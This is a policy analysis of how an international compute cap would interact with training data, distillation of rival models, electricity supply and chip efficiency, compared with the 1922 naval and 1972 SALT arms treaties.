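In mid-2025 ARI counted at least 47 copyright lawsuits over AI training data in the United States and about five in China. It added that the Communist Party could make the Chinese cases disappear. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of what companies are allowed to train on.

American courts gave developers a fair amount of freedom to train on copyrighted books in 2025. In June, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement covering about 500,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each. Days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, ruled for Meta in a similar case but warned that training on protected works without permission would often be illegal. If the Supreme Court took a similar view to Chhabria's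 warning, it would hurt American companies more than any of the settlements.

So far copyright has cost developers money more than it has kept them from using data. Anthropic's settlement was of the same order as its reported budget for practice environments. A compute cap could make this expense easier to bear, since a developer that can use only 1.7 trillion tokens in a training run has less need for a vast collection of books.

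Chinese developers also face legal limits on training data. Since August 2023, public AI services have had to train on lawfully obtained data and respect intellectual property. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should reject any source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, a category that in China includes much political writing. These rules burden developers, but the government can relax them whenever it thinks they are holding Chinese companies back.

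Government data programmes differ mainly in who can use the results. American public data will tend to spread to both countries, because the American AI Action Plan of 2025 calls for digitising federal datasets and publishing them with quality guarantees, and Chinese developers can download whatever the government publishes. Chinese state data mostly stays in China because companies need official approval before sending important data abroad.

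### Distillation and the dispute of 2026

Model-generated data crosses the border most easily. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms by collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In April, a White House memo accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns against American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

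Three US security agencies followed with a joint advisory on 8 September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that it named the three Chinese companies Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. Anthropic competes with both companies, and the counts depend on its own judgment of who was behind each account.

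The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. The commerce ministry said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Four of the companies named in the advisory did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. In July, Beijing had already accused US AI firms of training models on Chinese examples (AFP (2026), in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*).

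China's commerce ministry is right that the technique is common, but its defence doesn't answer the American complaint, which is about unauthorised access. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that Thinking Machines, an American company, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model, Inkling. It could do so legally because Kimi is an open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of theirs.

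CNAS cites an estimate by Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. If the exchanges attributed to Alibaba were as long, they contained between 1.4 and 3.8 trillion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on an estimated 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples.

It is harder to say how much this helped. Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Savings on a single benchmark can be far greater. The gains are also smaller when the student, the model that learns from the other's outputs, is smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while its student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and its student with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

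US officials tend to give distillation a large role in China's AI progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the distillation campaigns collected. CNAS adds that well-run companies would be unlikely to go to this trouble without some benefit. That shows the data was worth what the companies paid for it, but they may have paid little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

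Several technical observers are more sceptical about the role of distillation. Chan told Congress that it doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese researchers also publish real innovations. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls it a very good way to start teaching a model to reason, but not the main source of Chinese progress. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks distillation is becoming less important because developers now get more of their results from the reinforcement learning that follows it. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

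A direct test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American data, which CNAS expects to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A rougher test may already be under way, since EconoTimes reports that new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to Anthropic's early figures. But if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the cause will be hard to identify, because Washington restricted Chinese access to rented chips at about the same time.

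For now, a several-fold saving in compute seems a reasonable estimate for a developer that starts well behind, but not for one that is nearly level. A company that saves compute by copying can use it to try to get ahead, despite Bessent's claim in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

### What distillation would do to a cap

A limit on training runs covers the compute used to train a student model, but not the compute used for the teacher model it learns from. For example, the developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, used their own 8-billion-parameter model to train smaller ones.

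| Step | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 37 × 10²² |
| Generating the teacher's outputs | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Training a student with 1.5 billion parameters | 0.8 × 10²² |
| Training SmolLM2-1.7B, a similar-sized model, without this teacher | 5.6 × 10²² |

The student needed a seventh of the compute that SmolLM2 did, for competitive results on a set of multilingual tests. But its own training accounts for only about 2% of the compute in the first three rows. If the teacher belongs to a rival, the rival pays for the other 98%. (The Apertus students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each token, which teach more than plain text does, so a company that sees only a rival's answers would probably save less.)

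Suppose a freeze holds the compute ratio at 7 to 1, and distillation lets Chinese developers match American models with a third of the compute they would otherwise need. The effective ratio would then fall to 2.3 to 1. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the American lead would shrink from 1.8 years to about nine months. Under an equal ceiling, the two countries' new models would be more alike, and each country's developers would have less to learn from the other's models.

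The MIRI draft would cap new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, but the largest existing models have probably passed 10²⁶. Anyone who could train on the outputs of those older models would benefit from a hundred times more compute than the agreement allows for a new one. An equal cap would therefore favour American companies, which own most of the strongest old models and could train new ones on their outputs freely unless the agreement prohibited it. They could also use Chinese open models, while Chinese companies would have their own weaker models and whatever they could get from the American ones. Good protection against unauthorised distillation would matter more to Washington after the cap than before it.

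### Which advantages would last two years, and which ten

A country's data advantage matters under a compute cap if the data lets it train more capable models with the permitted compute and its rival cannot copy, buy or replace the data before the cap ends.

Under a two-year cap, the data each country has on the first day would matter most. Old models would give the largest advantage, mainly to the United States. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, new models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would take about four years to catch up with old ones trained with 10²⁶. If it grew tenfold each year, they would take two. Practice tasks would also favour the United States, provided it stopped selling them to China, because Chinese suppliers would need time to replace the American ones. China's larger population would hardly matter unless the cap were very loose.

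A ten-year cap would give China time to train its own experts and build its own practice environments. Old models would have lost most of their value for training new ones well before the cap ended. Data that takes years of operation to collect, such as recordings from millions of robots or medical histories that follow the same patients for a decade, would be harder to replace. If China keeps building robots faster than the United States and keeps the recordings at home, it could have a real advantage in robot data by the 2030s. American platforms would also keep collecting text and video worldwide, as long as other countries let them.

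## Ask when electricity would still matter

Of the four free inputs, electricity is where China's lead is largest and easiest to measure. Yew and Wen (2026), in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, report that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. Under a strict cap on chips, China could not use most of that electricity for AI. Without a cap, it may help make up for the American lead in chips, as popular accounts often claim.

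### Supply, data centres and prices

The table combines figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and national sources. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | about 4,400 TWh | 10,600 TWh |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | 53 GW | over three times France's total capacity |
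| Latest additions | 86 GW planned for 2026 | about 410 GW in the year to October 2026 |
| Data-centre use | 192 TWh in 2024 | 170 TWh in 2025 |
| Data-centre use in 2030, IEA projection | about 420 TWh | about 280 TWh |
| Data-centre use in 2030, national projection | 649 TWh | about 800 TWh |

The American capacity figures come from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) and include batteries, which store power but don't generate it. Batteries make up 24 of the 86 GW planned for 2026. That plan looks optimistic. Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that only about 22 GW of solar, battery and fossil-fuel plants started up in the first half of the year, though many projects finish late in the year.

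China's capacity figures also overstate its electricity supply, but for a different reason. The official data in Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026) imply that solar and wind, which stand idle much of the time, make up about three quarters of the 410 GW. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that the average Chinese plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, a third of the time and 214 hours less than a year before. It also reports that output from larger generators grew just 1.8% over those months. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that demand in 2026 will grow 5.5% in China and close to 2% in the United States. Given the slow growth in output, the Chinese forecast looks high unless rooftop solar and other small producers filled the gap. China is clearly adding capacity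 faster than it uses it.

Projections of data centres' electricity use differ widely. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* expects Chinese use to grow by about 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, quotes an official Chinese projection nearly three times the total the IEA's growth would produce. The two may define data centres differently, and the Chinese projection may be partly aspirational. If both national projections came true, data centres would use about 6% of China's electricity and nearly 12% of America's.

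Li, writing in the state-run Global Times, also says that China has cheaper power. For industry as a whole this seems to be wrong. Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026) cites an IEA finding that energy-intensive companies in the European Union paid over twice the American price in 2025 and nearly 50% more than the Chinese price. American companies therefore paid at most about three quarters of what Chinese ones did. Cheap gas, which provides 40% of American electricity (EIA, *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, 2026), helps keep American prices down. But China can put data centres where costs are low. Pochelyntsev (2026), in *The Race to Power AI*, says that building and running one in the west of the country costs 50% to 70% as much as in the east.

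### How badly does the United States lack power?

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the main limit on American computing capacity. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" with China. Elon Musk predicts that China will eventually have far more computing power than the rest of the world, partly because it is adding power plants much faster.

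Much of the American problem is connecting power plants and data centres to the grid. Before one can join, the grid operator has to study how it would change the flow of power and which lines would need upgrading. The median wait for a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Yew and Wen cite an IEA estimate that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies.

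Electricity supply is also tight in some places. PJM (2026), which runs the largest American grid, announced in July that it had secured 6,831 megawatts less than its reliability standard requires for 2028–29. It paid the highest price regulators allow, but only 525 megawatts came from new or upgraded plants. PJM says a shortfall means thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts.

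The most alarming figures count requests to connect to the grid, which overstate demand because many are speculative or duplicates for a single project. In October 2025, data centres wanting 143.5 GW were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, whose highest demand ever was 85.9 GW. Li cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that American grids will serve only about 28% of the more than 1,000 GW that data centres have requested. Even that share would be about 280 GW, over nine times what all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

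Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and companies have found ways round the grid. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply just 8 megawatts, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site. Power generated this way usually costs more. AI companies can afford it because electricity is a small part of their costs, as a rough calculation shows:

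- Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts a 1 GW data centre at about $10 billion for the facility and $20 billion for the chips. If both last five years, that is $6 billion a year.
- Running at full power all year, the site uses 8.76 TWh. At an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, this costs about $440 million.
- Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the yearly total by about 7%, while leaving the chips idle for a year would waste $4 billion.

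But money can't remove every delay. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* finds that a data centre running on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand. Turbines are scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) counts 47 GW of planned gas projects at American data centres, but construction has begun on only about a fifth of them. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States.

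So far the evidence supports those who think American companies can get around power shortages by paying more. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, when it should have fallen if a lack of power held the United States back more than a lack of chips held back China. China's chip shortage has been the tighter limit, though power shortages probably slow American companies and could slow them more by 2030.

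### More power for the same chips

ARI warns that AI is only as strong as its weakest input, and Pochelyntsev that the best chips are useless without a reliable power supply. Both are right, but the same logic applies in reverse, which popular accounts tend to miss. Electricity is a complement to chips, so whichever runs out first sets the limit:

chips running = the smaller of (chips allowed) and (available power ÷ power per chip)

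If a cap allowed 100,000 H100s, they would need more power than the chips' own rating suggests, because chips account for only about 40% of the power used in AI data centres. The rest goes to cooling, networking and other equipment. xAI's Colossus works out at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, or 1.4 using Epoch AI's figure of 280 megawatts. *Power & grid demand* lists a later stage of the site, with 275,796 H100-equivalents drawing 352 megawatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts each. At these rates, 100,000 H100s would need 130 to 150 megawatts, and the table uses 150.

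| Available power | H100s that can run | What 15 more megawatts would add |
|---|---|---|
| 75 MW | 50,000 | 10,000 chips |
| 135 MW | 90,000 | 10,000 chips |
| 150 MW | 100,000 | Nothing |
| 1,150 MW | 100,000 | Nothing |

The last row includes an extra gigawatt. Without the cap it could run about 670,000 more H100s, but with the cap it runs none.

The same holds for whole countries. If each country were capped at 5 million H100-equivalents, running them nonstop would take 7.5 GW, or 66 TWh a year. That is 1.5% of American electricity generation and 0.6% of Chinese. China now adds enough capacity to supply this in about three weeks, even if the new plants run only a third of the time. The United States has around 15 million H100-equivalents, so it would have to switch off two thirds of them, which would free some 15 GW, more than twice PJM's shortfall. A cap that strict would relieve the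 American power shortage and make China's surplus electricity useless for AI.

Under a freeze at present levels, neither country would need much new power for AI, because nearly all the permitted chips are already plugged in. A strict limit on training runs would make electricity almost irrelevant to training. On H100s at 40% of their peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about one million kilowatt-hours, which cost roughly $50,000 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

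### Where China's power would still help

Weak chips are the most important exception. The average chip in China has about half the computing power of those elsewhere. If it draws as much electricity, China needs 3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent where the United States needs 1.5, though the true ratio could be higher or lower. Under a ceiling of 5 million H100-equivalents, China's chips would then use up to 15 GW, still only 1.2% of its generation. The extra electricity would cost about $3.3 billion a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is small compared with the price of the chips.

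In this case electricity can partly substitute for chip quality, but only if the cap is measured in H100-equivalents, so that China can use twice as many weak chips and pay for the extra electricity. China would also have to make or buy the additional chips. If the cap is on the number of chips, more power can't make up for weak ones.

A cap that counts chips also doesn't limit how many hours they run, so a country with unreliable power would get less computing from the same quota. PJM is planning rules called "connect and manage", which would let data centres join the grid sooner if they cut back when power is short. They would lose little computing, because grids are under strain for only a few hours a year. Switching off for 100 hours loses about 1% of a year's computing. A much worse shortage, which stopped American chips for a fifth of the time, would reduce a 7 to 1 lead only to 5.6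 to 1. A cap makes such a shortage less likely, because it stops AI companies from adding chips.

Electricity could also determine which country reaches a very high ceiling. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 100 million H100-equivalents would need 150 GW, or about 30% of American generation and 12% of Chinese generation. More efficient chips would lower those shares, but the United States might still have too little power to reach the ceiling. China's developers can use only 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by ChinaTalk's count, and would need about 35 times as many before their country's electricity gave them a lead.

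A treaty might limit training but exempt the use of finished models. American companies would then keep adding chips to serve customers or to run AI agents as researchers, and would keep facing grid delays. The IEA estimates that video generation and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. An extra gigawatt would still be worth more in the United States than in China, because American companies can buy the chips to go with it. China would benefit mainly from the American grid delays.

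Electricity would also matter when a cap ended. A government that expects the cap to lapse has a reason to build power lines while it lasts, because they take longer to build than data centres. China will probably build them anyway, since it plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, most of it for factories, cars and homes. It could then connect new chips quickly, including any it had stockpiled, while some American companies waited for grid connections. A cap lasting several years would give the United States time to clear its connection backlog, but it might not do so without pressure from data centres.

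### A cap set in watts

If the treaty limited electricity itself, China couldn't use its surplus for AI at all, and the efficiency of chips would become a free input:

compute = permitted watts × compute per watt

Suppose each country may use 10 GW. If the United States needs 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and China needs 3, the United States could run 6.7 million H100-equivalents and China 3.3 million. An equal limit on power would therefore give the United States twice as much compute as China.

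The limit would also loosen every year. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, so after five years the same 10 GW would provide more than five times as much compute. If Chinese chips improved by only 20% a year, the American lead would grow from 2:1 to 4.3:1 over the same period. The 20% rate is an assumption, but export controls that keep Nvidia's newest chips out of China make some gap likely.

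Whether Beijing should object depends on the alternative. An equal cap on watts would be worse for China than an equal cap in H100-equivalents, but much better, at least at first, than freezing the American lead at 7 to 1. It might therefore be a compromise. Freezing each country's watts at today's level would be the worst version for China, because the American lead would start at 7 to 1 and grow as American efficiency improved.

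Negotiators would also have to decide where to measure electricity use. If they measured it for the whole site, better cooling would leave more power for chips. Raising the chips' share from 40% to 50% would allow 25% more of them. Chinese engineers may be good at efficient cooling. Li visited a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips in Zhengzhou that sits in liquid coolant, and the staff said almost all the electricity goes into computing.

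On-site gas turbines bypass the grid's meters, so inspectors would have to measure their output separately. The 422 megawatts of turbines that xAI installed in Memphis could run about 280,000 H100s. Inspectors might also look for the recognisable power demand of AI data centres, which can swing by more than half of their capacity within a second, but operators are already installing batteries that smooth out these swings.

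### Which caps leave China's electricity idle

| Form of cap | Value of China's electricity for AI |
|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | Idle |
| Low equal ceiling, counted in chips | Idle, apart from a small gain if American chips have to pause |
| Low equal ceiling, counted in H100-equivalents | A modest advantage, because it makes up for inefficient chips |
| High equal ceiling | An advantage only once China has enough chips |
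| Limit on training, with the use of finished models exempt | An advantage if grid delays hold back American companies |
| Limit in watts | Idle, and American chip efficiency counts instead |

The value of China's electricity under a high ceiling depends on how long the cap lasts. Huawei produces so much less AI compute than Nvidia that a two-year cap would probably end before China had enough chips to use its spare power. Over ten years, China's chip industry might catch up, and a ceiling that looked harmless to Washington at the signing could then favour China because of its larger grid.

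## Check the reasoning against naval and missile treaties

No country has yet been subject to a compute cap, but rival powers have capped their most important weapons before while leaving much else unlimited. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers. Both treaties set unequal numbers, as a freeze on compute at 7 to 1 would. Under both, the side with the lower number later relied partly on things the treaty did not limit. Comparing these treaties with a compute cap requires knowing what each one limited, what it left unlimited, who expected to gain from what was left unlimited, and what happened.

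### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the three biggest navies were heading for a race in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the heaviest guns. When the Washington Conference opened in November 1921, the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap a large part of the American programme if the others did the same. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships under the final deal, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000.

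The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. (*The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) rounds these limits to 500,000 and 300,000.) The treaty stopped most construction of new capital ships for ten years and also limited aircraft carriers. Other warships could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry eight-inch guns, and each navy could build any number of them.

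Japan's naval planners had insisted on 70% of American strength and got 60%. In a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Sadao Asada writes that the planners had concluded from intelligence reports that the American fleet needed a superiority of at least 1.5 to 1 to cross the Pacific and win near Japan. A 70% ratio would have kept the Americans just below that threshold, at 1.43 to 1, while the 60% ratio put them above it, at 1.67 to 1.

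Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60% anyway because he knew Japan could not afford a shipbuilding race with the United States. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, which made it hard for either fleet to fight near Japan. Jon Hoffman, a US Marine Corps officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, estimated in 1991 that Japan would have had even less without a treaty, about 55%.

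France most clearly counted on the uncapped ships. It resented having to accept the same battleship tonnage as Italy, and it refused any limits on smaller vessels. According to John H. Maurer's chapter in the same book, the French government thought that building cruisers and submarines would keep it ahead of Italy and give it some leverage over Britain. Japan had similar hopes. A U.S. State Department telegram from November 1921 quotes a Japanese statement that Japan might want near equality with the greater navies in strictly defensive ships. Hughes seems to have expected little competition in uncapped ships, since he said that the treaty "absolutely ends" the naval race.

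Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, thought the treaty failed to limit industrial power, which mattered much more than ships. The United States could quickly turn its industrial power into warships once a war began, so it needed fewer of them in peacetime than Japan did. Limiting ships did not reduce that advantage. A compute cap that did not limit chip factories would likewise preserve the advantage of the country that could produce chips faster.

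### Cruisers, submarines and night drills

Competition soon moved to the ships whose numbers the treaty had not limited. The table's 1927 cruiser figures come from Hoffman, and its 1930 limits come from the London Naval Treaty, which extended the limits to smaller ships.

| Ships | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 limit | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
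| Aircraft carriers, 1922 limit | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Modern cruisers, built or under construction in 1927 | 155,000 | 214,000 | 138% |
| Heavy cruisers, 1930 limit | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers, 1930 limit | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers, 1930 limit | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines, 1930 limit | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Within five years of signing, Japan had gone from an agreed inferiority in battleships to a clear lead in modern cruisers. The treaty was only part of the reason. According to *Japan's Navy*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, the Japanese navy denied in July 1922 that it was evading the limits and said its planned cruisers, destroyers and submarines totalled about 14,000 tons less than in its 1921 programme. So Japan had wanted many of these ships before the cap. The cap probably made them more important to its plans, because they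 could weaken an enemy fleet that Japan could no longer hope to match.

The navy's new strategy of 1923 gave this task to large, fast submarines, which would wear down the American battleships as they crossed the Pacific. Heavy cruisers later took on part of the same job. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, quotes Asada's judgment that Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design, with ships that were faster than the American ones, had a longer range and carried more guns. Some of that quality came from cheating. Hoffman reports that Japan understated the size of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, nearly a third of the legal maximum. (The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were also 3,000 tons over their limit.)

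Japan also tried to make up for missing ships with better crews. Katō Kanji took command of the Combined Fleet in December 1926 and ordered relentless night exercises. One moonless night in August 1927, four cruisers collided in two separate accidents, with 120 casualties. Katō told his commanders that they had to drill even more, since the navy had put all its energy into such exercises ever since it accepted the 60% ratio. According to Asada, he decided a few years later that the navy had relied too heavily on drill, especially once heavy cruisers became so powerful, and that even 70% of American strength would not be enough. Skill had made up for only some of the missing tonnage. Under a tight limit on experiment compute, extra researchers would likewise make up for only some of the missing compute if they are poor substitutes for chips.

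Aircraft carriers mattered more than any of this, and the navies largely failed to foresee it. The treaty capped carriers too, but so far above what anyone owned that it encouraged navies to build them. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted two large hulls of its own. Yet the US Navy's General Board ranked carriers last in its budget requests and modernising battleships first, according to Hoffman. Analysts who rank the uncapped inputs under a compute cap could make a similar mistake, since the naval professionals of the 1920s misjudged carriers despite having every reason to get the ranking right.

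### Extending the limits in 1930

The United States tried to apply the 60% ratio to smaller ships at Geneva in 1927. The talks failed, mainly because the British and Americans disagreed about cruisers. By the 1930 London conference, Katō Kanji could argue that Japan already had 74% of American strength in these classes and over 80% in heavy cruisers, so a 60% ratio would take away relative strength Japan already had.

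The compromise gave Japan almost exactly 70% overall. Japan got only 60% in heavy cruisers, but the Americans promised to delay three of theirs, which kept Japan slightly above 70% in practice until 1936. It also got equality in submarines, but at 52,700 tons rather than the 78,000 it had asked for. Reijirō Wakatsuki, who led the Japanese delegation, thought this met his country's main demands in substance, but the naval staff thought it ruined their war plan, which depended on large numbers of submarines.

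The dispute split the Japanese navy and did lasting political damage. An attacker fatally wounded Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi in November 1930, and over the next few years the treaty's opponents forced out many of the officers who had supported it. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty system, and the limits lapsed two years later. The unequal ratios had made the treaties easy to attack politically, even though many historians think Japan gained more than any other country from the Washington agreements. A Chinese government that accepted a freeze at 7 to 1 would have to defend a much worse ratio than Japan's at home.

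Writers still disagree about whether Japan gained because the treaties did not limit some types of ship or because the Americans failed to build them. Hoffman blames Congress, which authorised just one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines between 1923 and 1932, fewer than the treaties allowed. He adds that the London treaty restrained Japan, whose building programme fell to a postwar low in 1930 and 1931. Costlow replies that the treaties made Congress reluctant to spend, because it expected further agreements to limit or scrap the new ships. The two explanations are fairly compatible. An uncapped input helps only a country that invests in it, and a cap can make a country less willing to invest, particularly a democracy that agreed to the cap to save money.

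American industry eventually proved decisive, as Katō Kanji had feared. By 1939 the United States had more warships under construction than Japan. Costlow quotes a warning in a Japanese government document from September 1941 that American naval strength would overtake Japan's after the autumn of 1942. He argues that the prospect of losing this advantage helped persuade Japan to attack when it did. The end of a compute cap could be dangerous for the same reason if one side expected the other to add chips much faster once the limits lapsed.

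*Disarmament in Perspective* (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1968) offers a simpler explanation for the collapse. It argues that governments signed the naval treaties largely to save money, and that the system failed when Japan came to value an empire more than the savings. On this view, the uncapped ships did not cause the collapse, although they gave Japan a better navy by the time it left.

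### Why limits on numbers push rivals towards quality

In a 1958 essay on arms races, the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished races in numbers from races in quality. He argued that limits on numbers tend to turn a race in numbers into a race in quality, because countries can agree more easily on how many weapons each may have than on what their engineers may invent.

In a 1973 essay, Hedley Bull, an international relations scholar at Oxford, applied the naval experience to the missile talks. According to the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Bull pointed out that limits on big-gun warships had encouraged work on carriers and submarines, which the negotiators had not intended. He warned that the superpowers could repeat this if they limited only intercontinental nuclear weapons.

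Some negotiators wanted that result. John D. Maurer, a historian of the missile talks (not John H. Maurer), argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that governments use treaties to seek advantage as well as to disarm or make war less likely. A treaty can steer competition away from the rival's strengths, or delay it until conditions are better. Both sides may sign because each expects to win the competition that remains, and sometimes one of them is mistaken.

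Unequal or incomplete caps are easier to agree on than a strict theory of relative gains would suggest. If Washington believes chip quality will decide who leads under a cap and Beijing believes algorithms will, both could expect to lead and sign the same text. But the deal may not last once one side discovers it was wrong.

### Missile launchers, 1972

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, produced two agreements in 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. The launcher freeze covered silos and submarine tubes that were already under construction, which gave the following totals by official American figures:

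| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Each side could replace old land-based launchers with new ones on submarines, as long as its total did not rise. The United States could have up to 710 submarine launchers and the Soviet Union up to 950. In total, the Soviet Union had 38% more launchers than the United States.

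Washington had several reasons to accept this. It had no plans to build more launchers during those five years, while the Soviet Union was adding them quickly, so the freeze mainly constrained the Soviets. The agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many, and it did not limit accuracy or the number of warheads on a missile. Since 1970 the United States had been deploying missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and the Soviet Union had none.

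The arithmetic has the same form as the formula for effective compute:

warheads = launchers × warheads per launcher

SALT I capped the first factor and left the second free. *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows from the records that American officials saw this as an opportunity. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told President Nixon that the United States could stay ahead cheaply by making its missiles more accurate, because "we have the technological capability that far outstrips the Soviet Union."

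Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, thought this advantage would be temporary. Soviet missiles were bigger and could lift more weight, so once Soviet engineers had also learned to put several warheads on one missile, each could carry more warheads than an American missile. The Soviet Union also had more launchers, which would multiply the difference. In September 1972, Congress approved the Interim Agreement with an amendment by Jackson that asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union.

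Jackson was largely right about the missiles on land. The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in the mid-1970s, about five years after the United States. By the early 1980s it had 308 SS-18s, its heaviest missile, which could carry up to 3,080 warheads at ten each. America's land-based missiles carried about 2,150 in total, because 550 had three warheads each and the rest had one. The United States kept its lead in warheads on submarines and bombers, so the overall balance changed much less than the balance on land.

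Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, judges SALT I against one of its stated aims, stopping the growth of Soviet forces that could destroy protected targets such as missile silos. By that standard it failed, since the new Soviet warheads were well suited to destroying such targets. But Soviet engineers would surely have developed multiple warheads without a treaty, and they might have put them on even more launchers. The mistake was to expect the American lead in multiple warheads, which the treaty did not limit, to last.

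Later negotiators followed Jackson's amendment on numbers. In 1974 the two governments agreed in outline on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 kept the principle of equality but left the difference in missile size. Maurer says that SALT II stalled in the Senate because conservatives objected that it did not limit the size of Soviet missiles, although the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 also did much to prevent ratification. No treaty dealt with missile size directly until START I in 1991, 19 years after Jackson complained about it. The Soviets then agreed to dismantle half of their heavy missiles and to cut the total weight their missiles could lift by nearly 50%.

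### Missile defence and the bet on research

The ABM Treaty is perhaps closer to a compute cap with equal ceilings. It allowed each country two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. It banned the testing of some new kinds of defence but did not restrict earlier stages of research.

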